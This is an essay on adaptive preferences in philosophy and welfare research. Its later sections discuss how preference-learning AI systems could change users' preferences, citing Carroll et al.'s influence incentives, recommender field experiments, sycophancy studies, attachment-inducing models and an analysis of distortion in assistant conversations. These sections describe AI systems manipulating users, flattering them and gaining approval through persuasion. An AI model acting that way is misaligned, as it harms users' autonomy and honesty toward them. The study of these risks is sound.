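Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) introduced the term "adaptive preference" using the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. In the chapter of the same name, Elster asks why a society should be guided by what people want if they adjust their wants to what they can have. For a utilitarian, nobody loses anything when the fox goes without grapes, since he thinks they are sour, but he thinks so only because he is sure he can't have them. As Richard Holton explains in a preface to the 2016 edition, if preferences adapted to everything, they would also give a utilitarian no guidance, because people would be satisfied whatever anyone did.

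Elster contrasts the fox with someone who plans her character by noticing a limit and deliberately shaping her wants to fit it. A fox who knew he couldn't reach the grapes might try to acquire a taste for blackberries. Elster thinks this can be good for a person's autonomy. He also observes that people who adapt without noticing tend to devalue what they can't have, often more than they need to, while people who plan their characters tend to place more value on what they can have.

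Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the distinction between adapting one's preferences and planning one's character matters, but argues that Elster fails to draw it. Elster can't just say that the fox's change was unconscious, because people don't consciously cultivate hunger or sleepiness either. Nor can he say that planners shape their wants to fit their second-order preferences. Colburn borrows Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to be obedient, who doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she didn't feel that reluctance. If she suppresses it, she would count as planning her character on this proposal, even though her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to having few options.

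Colburn's own answer is that the fox's preference has a covert cause, one that could not explain the preference if the fox knew about it. The fox can't think, "These grapes are sour because I can't reach them." Colburn compares him to cinemagoers who want ice cream because the manager has hidden single-frame advertisements in the film. If they find out, they must either think of some other reason to want ice cream or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, applies the idea to a woman who gave up science because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her. She doesn't believe that women are bad at science, so once she learns what happened, she can't accept it as her reason for giving up. If she had instead discovered that she lacked the talent, she might have been content with her change of career.

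Other philosophers look for a mistake in the fox's reasoning. Luc Bovens, in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), argues that sour grapes leave a person with preferences that don't fit together, whereas character planning doesn't. The fox still likes ripe grapes in general, for instance, and has no reason to think that these are different. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) makes a similar point about choosing a car. A woman with a long commute ranks fuel economy above an elegant interior. If she can't get the economical car, she has a good reason to buy the elegant one, but no reason to think that fuel economy matters less, because her commute is as long as ever.

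Even a moderate Humean can use this criticism, because it doesn't depend on whether grapes are worth wanting. But the criticism is easy to escape, because the fox's preferences become consistent again if he loses his taste for all grapes.

In 2020 Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent published six experiments, with 1,304 participants in total, that offer some evidence that people behave like the fox. In the basic design, people took a practice test and received randomly assigned feedback. Those told they had done badly expected a top score on the next round to bring them less happiness than the others expected. When the experimenters gave everybody a top score, the two groups were about equally happy. Those given bad feedback had therefore underestimated how much they would enjoy success, which was a mistake even by the standard of their own feelings. But a disappointing practice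 test is a small setback, and the experiments don't show how people adapt to limits that last for decades.

Older research tested whether people come to like an option less after turning it down. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods, let them choose one of two as a gift, and then asked for the ratings again. The women tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that this could happen even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, and a woman's choice is further evidence of what she preferred all along, so her second ratings should tend to agree with it. A 2021 meta-analysis of studies designed to avoid this problem still found that choosing has a moderate effect on preferences.

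### Contentment in bad conditions

The economist Amartya Sen worried about people who have learned from hardship to expect little. If a government measured welfare by whether people get what they want, a beggar who had stopped hoping for anything might seem to need less help than a disappointed millionaire. Sen cited a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. Widows were among the most neglected people in Indian society, so Sen thought it very unlikely that they were so much healthier.

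Martha Nussbaum gives similar examples in *Women and Human Development*. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for most of her life. Only men moved up to better-paid work, and she seemed to regard this as natural. Nussbaum also describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who apparently felt no anger at their lack of clean water until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. She concludes that policy should not treat all existing preferences alike, and uses her list of capabilities to judge what these women lack.

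The people in Sen's and Nussbaum's examples are unlike the fox. Begon notes that the people Sen describes often know they are suffering and consciously try to bear it, so they don't seem to be fooling themselves. Unreflectiveness also doesn't explain why some preferences are troubling. One woman may want to undergo genital cutting without having thought about it, and another may be just as unreflective in not wanting it. Most people would be suspicious only of the first woman's preference, so their reason must concern what she wants or the pressures on her.

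In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader thinks a preference deserves suspicion if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in circumstances that don't support flourishing, and she might be persuaded to change it under scrutiny and in better circumstances. A woman who regularly eats too little so that her husband can have more would probably meet all three criteria. An executive who wrecks her health through overwork would not meet the second, because she has had plenty of other options.

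Khader doesn't assume that such a woman has no self-respect. The woman may compare herself confidently with her neighbours, or eat less as part of a bargain that keeps her housed. Khader therefore wants development workers to talk to her before deciding what she would prefer in better conditions. This makes Khader's account more respectful and easier to test than a simple appeal to false consciousness. But it still depends on an account of flourishing, so someone who rejects every standard for judging the content of preferences can't use it.

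### Would they take something better?

Harriet Baber replies that most of the people in Nussbaum's examples don't have adaptive preferences, but settle for their lives because they don't have, or don't know about, anything better. If Jayamma would have taken a promotion as soon as someone offered it, her silence shows only that she saw no point in complaining. A preference utilitarian can then say she was badly off because she wasn't getting what she preferred. Baber also argues that people who do acquire a taste for bad conditions are usually better off if they can satisfy it.

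Baber is surely right about many cases, and this matters for how researchers collect evidence. Begon distinguishes between what people choose, how satisfied they say they are, and what they would prefer if they had other options. A disabled student may decide not to go to university because the universities she knows exclude people like her. Her choice makes sense, but she would still rather attend an accessible university. A researcher who looked only at her choice would wrongly conclude that she didn't want higher education.

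Baber's reply doesn't help with someone who would refuse the better option. Begon also describes a disabled person who has come to believe that university isn't for people like her, and who holds this belief consistently enough for it to survive reflection. A preference utilitarian can say that better information would change her mind, and that may well be true. But if it didn't, he would have to accept that she is no worse off for staying away.

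Donald Bruckner (2009) thinks critics have condemned far too many adaptive preferences. People come to like the food they grew up with and aim for careers that are open to them, and he sees nothing irrational in this. His test is whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection. He admits that "reflection" needs a clearer definition, since someone might endorse circular preferences on reflection. Requiring full information, however, would be too demanding. Tore Sandven, in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), likewise denies Elster's claim that adapting to what is possible conflicts with being autonomous and rational.

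Someone who aims very low just to avoid disappointment would also pass Bruckner's test. Critics say that a talented person who does this wastes her life. Bruckner resists the objection, and he can fairly ask what standard the critics are using. If they answer that developing one's talents is good whether or not one wants to, the dispute is about reasons that don't depend on desire.

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), Dale Dorsey takes no position on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are bad, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. Suppose two sisters prefer unpaid housework to a career. One grew up where women had no other choice, and the other turned down several good jobs. If depending entirely on a husband is bad for the first sister, it is presumably bad for the second too, although she didn't adapt. If it isn't bad for the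 second, perhaps the problem for the first is that somebody denied her a choice. Either way, the fact that the first sister adapted doesn't seem to help explain what is wrong in her case.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* answers Dorsey by pointing to the mistake about cars, in which a person lets a car's unavailability change her opinion of its qualities. This is a real mistake, and adaptation causes it. But she would make the same sort of mistake if she decided that the economical car was unattractive because a rival had bought one. Dorsey could say that the fault in both cases is bad reasoning, and that adaptation is just one of its causes.

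### Wanting less on purpose

Stoics and Buddhists recommend a kind of adaptation that most modern writers treat as a problem. The Stoic Epictetus, who had been a slave, advised people to wish for events to happen as they do, rather than demand that events happen as they wish. Buddhists traditionally teach that craving causes suffering, and that suffering ends when craving ends. Fehige's view gives this advice some support, since it implies that a person with no frustrated preferences can't be better off.

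La Fontaine ended his version of the fable by asking whether the fox's remark wasn't better than complaining. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, whom Elster quotes at the start of his chapter, answered that the remark would be good Buddhism if it didn't rest on an illusion about the grapes. A Buddhist tries to see through desire itself, and can do this while admitting that the grapes are sweet.

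The Stoics thought it sensible to choose health over illness when one has the choice, but denied that anyone needs health to live well. A Stoic who falls ill can therefore keep the opinion of health she had when she was well, whereas the fox's opinion of the grapes depends on whether he can reach them. This difference is a reasonable way to tell sincere detachment from sour grapes without deciding whether the Stoics were right about health.

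In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, Elster says he had earlier been too enthusiastic about the idea that people can plan their characters. Some states are hard to reach by aiming at them. Trying to fall asleep can keep an insomniac awake, and trying hard not to want a cigarette means thinking about cigarettes.

A more serious worry is that deliberate detachment may help people put up with injustice. Colburn relays David Zimmerman's objection that Elster can't distinguish character planning from self-abnegation. In self-abnegation, a person with terrible options consciously gets rid of every desire that makes her unhappy. A slave who did this would be following Epictetus's advice. He might suffer less, and if escape is impossible it is hard to blame him. But he would be less likely to notice a chance to escape, and his owner would find him easier to control. The Stoics could say that it is still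 up to him whether to resist. But their advice works best for people who judge correctly what they can change, and someone who has long lived under oppression may judge this badly.

### Believing people who say their lives are good

Many disabled people say that their lives go well, which surprises many non-disabled people. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger called this the disability paradox in 1999, after interviewing 153 disabled people. Just over half of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. A skeptic could dismiss these answers as adaptive preferences.

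The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks this temptation is dangerous. She argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that being disabled makes someone different but does not by itself make her worse off. If outsiders can dismiss people's testimony about their own lives as the result of adaptation, they can keep any prejudice they started with. They could have dismissed gay people's reports of happiness in the same way. Barnes would distrust a preference only if it clashed with the rest of the person's life, such as her anxieties or fears. Begon replies that many women who have accepted everyday sexism feel no such clash, while people often feel anxious about things they are right to prefer, such as having a child.

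Begon proposes asking what someone wants to use the preference for. A person can judge her own well-being reliably without being a reliable guide to what society owes her. The student who stays away from an unwelcoming university may be acting in her interests, but her decision doesn't show that the university has treated her fairly. Conversely, a deaf man might persuade himself that music is worthless for reasons he wouldn't accept if he noticed them. His preference may then be a poor guide to his interests, but Begon doesn't think this is a matter of justice as long as he has access to other kinds of art.

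Richard Lucas (2007) used two large surveys that follow the same people for years to study how life satisfaction changes after someone becomes disabled. In the German survey, 679 people acquired a long-term disability, and he followed them for about seven years before and after it began. The British survey included 272 such people. Life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the survey and on how severe the disability was, and recovered little afterwards. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), also using British data, estimated that people regained about 30 per cent of the loss after a severe disability and about 50 per cent after a moderate one. They defined disability and measured adaptation differently from Lucas, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

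Neither study supports the popular belief that people soon get completely used to anything. The studies don't refute Barnes either. People who become disabled may also lose their jobs and find they can't get into their friends' houses, and a better-designed society could prevent some of that. The surveys followed people who became disabled during the study, so they show little about people who were born disabled and never had to adjust.

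Satisfaction is also not the same as preference, as researchers found when they studied people with colostomies. In a colostomy, a surgeon brings part of the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, and waste collects in a bag. Researchers can ask people how much of their remaining life they would give up to live without one. Someone who thinks eight years without a colostomy would be as good as ten years with one gives life with a colostomy a value of 0.8. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) compared current patients, members of the public, and former patients whose colostomies had been reversed. Current patients gave higher values than either of the other groups. The public's lower values might be explained by not knowing what a colostomy is like, but the former patients had lived with one.

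Under Mill's test, former patients should be the most competent judges, because they have lived both with and without a colostomy. But they may remember the colostomy as worse than it was, or current patients may have forgotten how much they would enjoy life without one. The comparison doesn't show which group is right, so a theorist who relies on better-informed preferences can't settle the matter just by asking people with more experience.

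Former patients may also have adapted less to the colostomy because they expected it to be temporary. A 2009 study by Smith and colleagues supports this possibility. They followed patients for six months after surgery and found that those with permanent colostomies became more satisfied with their lives, while those who hoped for a reversal didn't. If this result is typical, people adapt more readily once they stop expecting things to change. That is good for patients whose condition can't change, but it could harm people who wrongly believe theirs can't.

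### The fox, a servant and an injured climber

Philosophers have proposed several criteria for a bad adaptation, and these classify the following three cases differently. The fox decides the grapes are sour without noticing why. Agnes is a housemaid in a village where girls like her have always gone into service. She has thought about it, believes it is her proper place, and says she wouldn't want anything else. Tom was a keen climber until he injured his spine. After a bad year he decided to take up wheelchair racing, and he now cares about it as much as he used to care about climbing.

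| Mark of a bad adaptation | The fox | Agnes | Tom | What a judge must settle first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious cause | Yes | Partly | Mostly not | How the preference arose |
| Lost autonomy, on Colburn's account | Yes | No, if she accepts the real reasons for her preference | No | How the preference arose, and why autonomy matters |
| Unjust limits | No | Yes | Not from the injury itself | Which opportunities a society owes people |
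| Harm to welfare | Only if he could get the grapes | Disputed | Disputed | What is good for a person |

A judge can apply the first two marks without deciding whether grapes or domestic service are worth wanting. These marks work well for the fox, but they give the judge little reason to object to Agnes, whom Sen and Nussbaum would care about much more. Agnes knows how she was brought up and approves of it. Begon would still deny that she is fully autonomous, because her circumstances have left her with too few options. But nobody has every option, so Begon needs a theory of justice to determine which missing options matter.

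A judge who uses that theory can say that the village owed Agnes an education, and that her contentment doesn't change this, without saying that she is wrong to like her work. For many political purposes that is enough. But he still needs some view about what is worth having, since he must explain why the village owes girls schools rather than some other good.

Whether adapting has harmed someone's welfare depends even more on a standard for the content of preferences. If a person's welfare is just the satisfaction of her present preferences, neither Agnes nor Tom has lost anything by adapting. On an objective list that includes knowledge and control over one's life, Agnes is worse off than she thinks. On Barnes's view, Tom went through a bad year but needn't be worse off in the long run. Someone who puts physical ability on the list will say that he is. Even then, it would be odd to call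 his new preference a defect, since he can't climb and wanting to race does him good.

We could learn more about each case by making the missing option available. If the fox eats the grapes as soon as a branch falls, he was probably fooling himself. If Agnes accepts a place at a college, Baber was right about her. If she tries it for a year and comes home to the same job, an outsider has much less reason to call her preference adaptive, though he might still think it is a mistake. But someone has to choose which options to offer her, and neighbours who think service is the best life for a girl like Agnes may not offer her any.

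## Do preference learning systems make people easier to satisfy?

Agnes's village limited what she could have, and her wants adapted to those limits. A preference learning system may affect wants more directly, because it acts on people while it learns from them. Its designers also usually train it to score well on some measure of their satisfaction. Suppose Ruth asks an AI assistant to help her stop smoking. The assistant could earn good ratings by helping her get through the first month without cigarettes. It could also earn them, perhaps more easily, by soothing her worries about her lungs until she was content to smoke.

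Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, in which Alice asks an assistant for help with eating healthily. They point out that if the assistant talks her out of caring about her diet, she really is satisfied, so her ratings would give the designers no sign that anything had gone wrong.

### Easier to predict or easier to satisfy

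One of that paper's co-authors, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had already warned about social media in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The programs that choose what people see are often designed to maximise clicks. Russell argued that such a program can get more clicks by changing users so that their clicks become more predictable than by just learning what they like and supplying it. He suggested that this could push people towards extreme political views, because people with such views are more predictable. The 2024 paper describes the danger differently, saying that systems optimised in a straightforward way to satisfy people's future preferences will influence those preferences to be easier to satisfy.

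Suppose a music service plays Ruth one song a day, and she rates the song 10 if it is the kind she wants that day and 0 if it isn't. If she wants jazz on half the days and folk on the other half, and the service can't predict which day is which, it averages 5 whatever it plays. If she comes to want jazz every day, it averages 10. She is then easier to satisfy because she is easier to predict. But if she comes to want only one band whose records the service doesn't have, it can predict her perfectly and still score 0. And if she stops caring which kind she hears, it averages 10 without getting any better at predicting what she would choose.

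A researcher who finds that people's tastes have narrowed has evidence that they are more predictable. To show that they are also easier to satisfy, she would have to find that they now rate the same things more highly, or that they now want things the system can more easily supply.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues let a person's reward function change over time, whereas designers usually assume that each person has a single, fixed one. At each step, the outside world is in state s, the person is in condition θ, and the system takes an action a. The next state, s′, and the person's next condition depend on s, θ and a, and possibly on chance. Each condition has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same person may score the same event differently after she changes.

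The condition θ includes whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as her beliefs, moods and preferences. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because existing methods of learning reward functions don't reliably separate these things. For example, such a method might infer from someone's clicks that she prefers misleading headlines. So θ can change without any change in what the person wants for its own sake.

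An objective creates an influence incentive, in their sense, if every optimal policy for it makes the person's condition develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. The change counts even if it is an unplanned side effect of pursuing the objective.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it then does nothing, he goes back to normal. In his original condition, Bob scores being shown them at −100. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at every step, and Bob scores each step in the condition he is in at the time, the total over H steps is:

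−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

With a horizon of one step, influencing Bob loses 100 points. With two steps, it scores the same as doing nothing. With three it gains 100, and with ten it gains 800. Bob's objection subtracts 100 points once, and his approval then adds 100 points at every later step.

One defense of this result is that Bob's later enjoyment outweighs his initial disgust, just as a lifelong love of opera might outweigh a few dull evenings. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes his scores in the two conditions are on the same scale and can be added together. The original Bob could try to prevent the influence by making his objection larger as the horizon grew, but the later Bob could inflate his approval in response, and neither would ever have a reason to stop.

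They also find that the same mathematical structure can describe an app that nudges a tired person into exercising. Many people would welcome that influence, so the numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether a change is objectionable.

Another of their examples is closer to the later form of Russell's worry. A person originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced she scores them at 25 and 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both conditions. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing her twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximises the total will therefore influence her, although she would not choose this in either condition. She becomes easier to satisfy only in the sense that she gives higher scores.

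### Who gives the score

Scoring each step by the person's current condition sounds fair, since she is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues think this is generally how recommender systems work when they are trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a score. The score is usually some measure of engagement, such as clicks, and each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. The system can learn how she will respond later, as it can learn any other fact about its environment.

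Scoring everything by a person's final preferences creates an even stronger incentive to influence that person. In Bob's case, the system then benefits from influencing him even if it plans only one step ahead, because Bob gives the score after he has become a conspiracy theorist, so his original objection has no effect on it.

People often judge experiences afterwards, and they may judge them better for having had them. Carroll and colleagues compare this way of scoring to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models. People read several answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Since people choose after reading, an answer can win by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts. The comparison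 is loose, because the people who compare answers needn't be the people who later use the assistant. But it explains how training could reward persuasion even if no designer wanted that.

Using only the person's original preferences avoids some of these incentives but may hold her to wants she would have outgrown.

The score can also rise without any change in the person. The blog post *Learning and manipulating learning* introduces research showing that an AI can manipulate even a seemingly sound learning process, such as starting with a guess about people's preferences and updating it on evidence. Someone has to specify how facts about the world bear on what people prefer, and a system that can affect those facts may be able to steer the conclusion. For instance, an assistant that asked Ruth about smoking only while she was enjoying a cigarette would record her as more contented than she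 is.

### Longer and shorter horizons

If influencing Bob increases reward only after three steps, designers might try training the system on only the next step or two of reward. This removes some incentives for influence, since a system can't learn a strategy that takes fifty steps if its training never counts more than ten. A short horizon can also make influence not worthwhile because the system doesn't have time to make up the reward it loses at the start.

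Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the second point for simple cases in which outcomes are certain and a person who has changed can't change back. If the system can earn a higher long-run average score per step after influencing her than it ever could without doing so, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to influence her. Any initial loss in score becomes negligible when averaged over enough steps. Real people are less predictable and can often change back, so the theorem doesn't show that every system with a long horizon will manipulate its users.

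But a short horizon can create an incentive of its own. A misleading headline gets a click today and makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A system that optimizes only for today's click will show the headline, whereas one with a longer horizon can take the lost trust into account. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, and that its test succeeded.

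Some kinds of influence earn more than doing nothing only over a middle range of time horizons. In an example from the paper's appendix, doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each step, like a craze that wears off. Over five steps, influence earns 4 points and doing nothing earns 5. Influence leads by 10 to 6 over six steps and stays ahead up to fifteen, but over sixteen it falls behind, by 15 to 16.

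A designer would therefore need to know how long each kind of influence takes to increase the system's reward, and a real service can influence people in many ways at once. Lengthening the horizon to discourage misleading headlines could give the system an incentive to encourage compulsive use.

### Simulated users and real feeds

These examples show what the highest-scoring system would do, but they don't show that any real system has learned to do it. The earliest tests used simulated people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used records of past interactions to train a model that predicts how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They could then compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", such as those that would have occurred without the recommender's interference, and penalise the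 recommender for going further.

In experiments with simulated users, the model successfully estimated users' preferences and how they would respond to new recommenders. This is evidence that designers could detect such influence before releasing a system. But the experiments didn't change any real person's beliefs, ratings or preferences. Real people may also be harder to influence for long. In other experiments, robots designed to influence people succeeded over the first few interactions, but participants then learned to avoid or ignore the robots.

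Field experiments on recommenders involve real people, but most measure political attitudes. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for a random selection of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no significant change in their political attitudes or polarisation. In a related experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes chosen in advance.

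These results count against the idea that feeds quickly remake people's politics. They are weaker evidence about what the feeds had already done, because most participants had been using them for years. Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off in a 2023 experiment on X, published in 2026. Over seven weeks, users who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed became more engaged and moved towards more conservative positions on some issues. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Someone who tested only turning the algorithm off would have concluded that it had no effect.

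The X experiment shows that a recommender can change stated opinions, some of which were beliefs about events rather than preferences. It doesn't show that people came to want different things for their own sake. The algorithm may have raised engagement by changing what users found engaging, or just by showing them more of what they already found engaging. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to show both groups the same posts at the end and compare their reactions.

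### Flattery

Language models can argue with people, reassure them and remember what they said, so they have more ways to influence someone than a program that only ranks posts. Recent experiments have focused on sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with its user.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts, with about 1,600 participants in total. People read a hypothetical exchange with an AI model in one experiment and chatted with a model live in the other. Those who got a sycophantic model were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict than those who got a less flattering one, by 28 per cent in the hypothetical exchange and 10 per cent in the live chat. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

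The drop in willingness to make amends is a change in people's intentions, and may not reflect a change in what they cared about. An analysis of the models' answers found that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Suppose Colin asks a sycophantic model about an argument with his colleague Ruth. He may decide not to apologise because the model has encouraged him to think only about his own side, though he values getting on with colleagues as much as before. That would be a change in his beliefs, or in what he was paying attention to.

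The higher ratings show that training on approval could favour flattery. They don't show that flattery made anyone easier to satisfy, because people may have enjoyed being agreed with before they ever used an AI model. To test whether flattery made people rate more generously or want more flattery, the experiment would have to continue, with both groups rating the same new answers.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests that flattery may improve users' ratings only up to a point. Participants talked with an AI given one of four personas: objective, ordinary baseline, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On average, they rated the baseline above both sycophantic personas for satisfaction and trust. The baseline averaged 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the objective persona. Training on such ratings would discourage bluntness but not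 necessarily encourage ever more flattery. However, the baseline may already have been fairly agreeable.

Participants changed their numerical opinion ratings in about 37 per cent of the discussions, which averaged fewer than four exchanges. Their odds of becoming less confident were about five times as high with the objective persona as with the baseline, although the estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 14). This suggests why an objective assistant might get worse ratings, since few people enjoy becoming less sure of themselves. But the people who lost confidence became, if anything, harder to please. The study is evidence that opinions and confidence changed after a short conversation, but it provides no evidence that anyone's intrinsic preferences did.

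### Wanting the company more than enjoying it

Attachment is a better candidate for a new intrinsic preference, because someone may come to want an AI model's company for its own sake. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to vary, by degrees, how relationship-seeking it was. They measured how distressed participants felt at being separated from the model, how well they felt it understood them, how much they relied on it and how willing they were to confide in it.

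Relationship-seeking models increased all four. The effect on attachment was greatest at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking. Distress at separation rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week across all conditions, and by about another 0.6 points a week for each unit of the dose. Meanwhile, people's ratings of the relationship's quality declined.

This resembles the split between wanting and liking that Berridge found in rats, which may explain why Ruth keeps buying cigarettes she barely enjoys. The comparison is imperfect because distress at losing something is only one sign of wanting it, and people could rely on a model because it was useful rather than because they wanted its company. Even so, this is more direct evidence of a new want than a change in someone's opinion of a policy. Distress rose under every condition, which suggests that regular use may create some attachment even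 when the model doesn't encourage it, but this is hard to confirm without a comparison group that used no model.

If people became more attached while thinking less of the relationship, they became less likely to leave but no easier to satisfy. Whether training would encourage this depends on what it rewards. A company that rewarded its model for high ratings would have a reason to correct the decline in quality. If it rewarded the model for return visits, attachment would raise the score even if people hardly enjoyed the visits. Russell's original warning about clicks fits this pattern better than the later one about satisfaction.

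### Moral verdicts in real conversations

Experiments can show what caused a change, but participants know they are in a study. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead looked at 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, from a week in December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic. They used Claude models to classify the conversations and did not read them themselves.

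The researchers looked for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a typical case involving value judgements, a user describes a quarrel with her partner and repeatedly asks who is right, and Claude calls the partner toxic and tells her to leave. The researchers counted this as severe if she systematically left moral judgements to Claude. Severe potential for distorted value judgements appeared in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, appearing in about one in 1,300 (0.076 per cent). Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent.

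The researchers also searched for signs that the potential distortion had actually happened, such as a user saying that she regretted taking Claude's advice. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but none of distorted value judgements. The classifications are also rough. More than 95 per cent fell within one level of a human's rating, but there were only four levels, so a classifier could rate a moderate case as severe and still count as agreeing.

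Finding no distorted value judgements is only weak reassurance. A user may regret a decision and never tell Claude. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs kept them, and someone whose values had changed would be even less likely to complain. Bob would express no regret after becoming a conspiracy theorist, and would give the system the highest rating. The study also counts a value judgement as distorted only if it departs from the person's own values, so a judgement that follows from newly changed values might not count. This method is therefore better at detecting when people act against their preferences than when their preferences have changed.

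In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated positively more often than average. This doesn't show that the conversations made people easier to satisfy. In the value-judgement cases, nearly all the users had asked for a verdict, and they may have been pleased to get one. Potential for distortion also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say whether the change was in the models, the users, or only which users left ratings.

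The ratings still matter for training. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to predict which answers people prefer and to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. It sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for distortion. An assistant trained on such scores could learn to give more verdicts without changing anyone's values, because many users already want to be told who is right.

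## What should a preference learning system do when preferences shift?

Alice, whose assistant might learn to talk her out of caring about her diet, could also change her mind on her own. In Carroll and colleagues' fuller version of the case, she first tells the assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Telling the assistant to follow Alice's preferences doesn't settle what it should do, because both instructions express her preferences. A moderate Humean can't settle it either, because Alice's rankings may have been internally consistent both times, and the requirement of consistency gives neither set of rankings authority over the other.

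### Eight ways to count a person's selves

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer could give a system when the person it serves may change. They use a person's "selves" to mean the same person at times when she would rate things differently. A small example shows how the objectives lead to different choices.

Suppose Ruth is learning the piano with an app. In each of five periods, the app can give her a lesson, play recordings for her or do nothing. As a learner, she rates a lesson at 3 and listening at −2, because listening takes up time she meant to spend practising. But one period of listening permanently turns her into a contented listener, who rates lessons at 0 and listening at 8. She rates doing nothing at 0 both before and after the change.

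Five lessons leave Ruth a learner, so they score 15 whether the app uses her ratings at the start, at the end or at each moment. For five periods of listening, the choice of ratings matters:

- Current reward uses the ratings she has in each period: −2 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 30.
- Initial reward uses the ratings she started with: 5 × −2 = −10.
- Final reward uses the ratings she ends up with: 5 × 8 = 40.

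An app that maximises current or final reward will therefore turn Ruth into a listener, and one that maximises initial reward will keep giving her lessons.

Three more objectives limit the app's reasons to change Ruth's preferences. Natural-course reward uses the ratings she would have had if the app had done nothing. Constrained reward uses her current ratings, but allows only plans under which her preferences develop as they would have without the app. Short-sighted reward counts only the next period, so later gains from listening don't affect the app's choice. Without the app, Ruth would have stayed a learner, and a learner prefers a lesson now to a recording now, so all three objectives lead to lessons.

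Under privileged reward, the designer picks one set of ratings as correct and scores everything by it. The app gives lessons if the designer picks the learner's ratings and plays recordings if he picks the listener's.

Carroll and colleagues designed the eighth objective so that the system doesn't have to favor any one self. A plan passes their test only if every self the person could become would rate the whole plan at least as highly as inaction. From the plans that pass, the system chooses one that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. If the app plays recordings in n of the five periods and gives lessons in the rest, the learner scores the plan at 15 − 5n and the listener scores it at 8n. Five lessons pass, with scores of 15 and 0, but five periods of listening fail because the learner scores them at −10. Plans with up to three periods of listening pass, and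 the objective gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.

This every-self test protects the learner less than it seems to, since a single period of listening is enough to change Ruth for good. It also doesn't account for the order of events. The learner rates one period of listening followed by four lessons at 10, and the listener rates it at 8, so the plan passes. But Ruth would dislike the listening while she was still a learner, then sit through four lessons that no longer interested her. Her ratings at the time would add up to −2, worse than if the app had done nothing.

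In other cases the test is too strict. Suppose the listener rated lessons at −13. Two lessons and three periods of listening would get 0 from the learner but −2 from the listener. Every other plan that included a lesson or a recording would also fall below 0 for one of them, so only inaction would pass. Carroll and colleagues expect this to happen in many real settings. They suggest that designers who find that only inaction passes should ask whether to build the system at all.

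### Derek the poet

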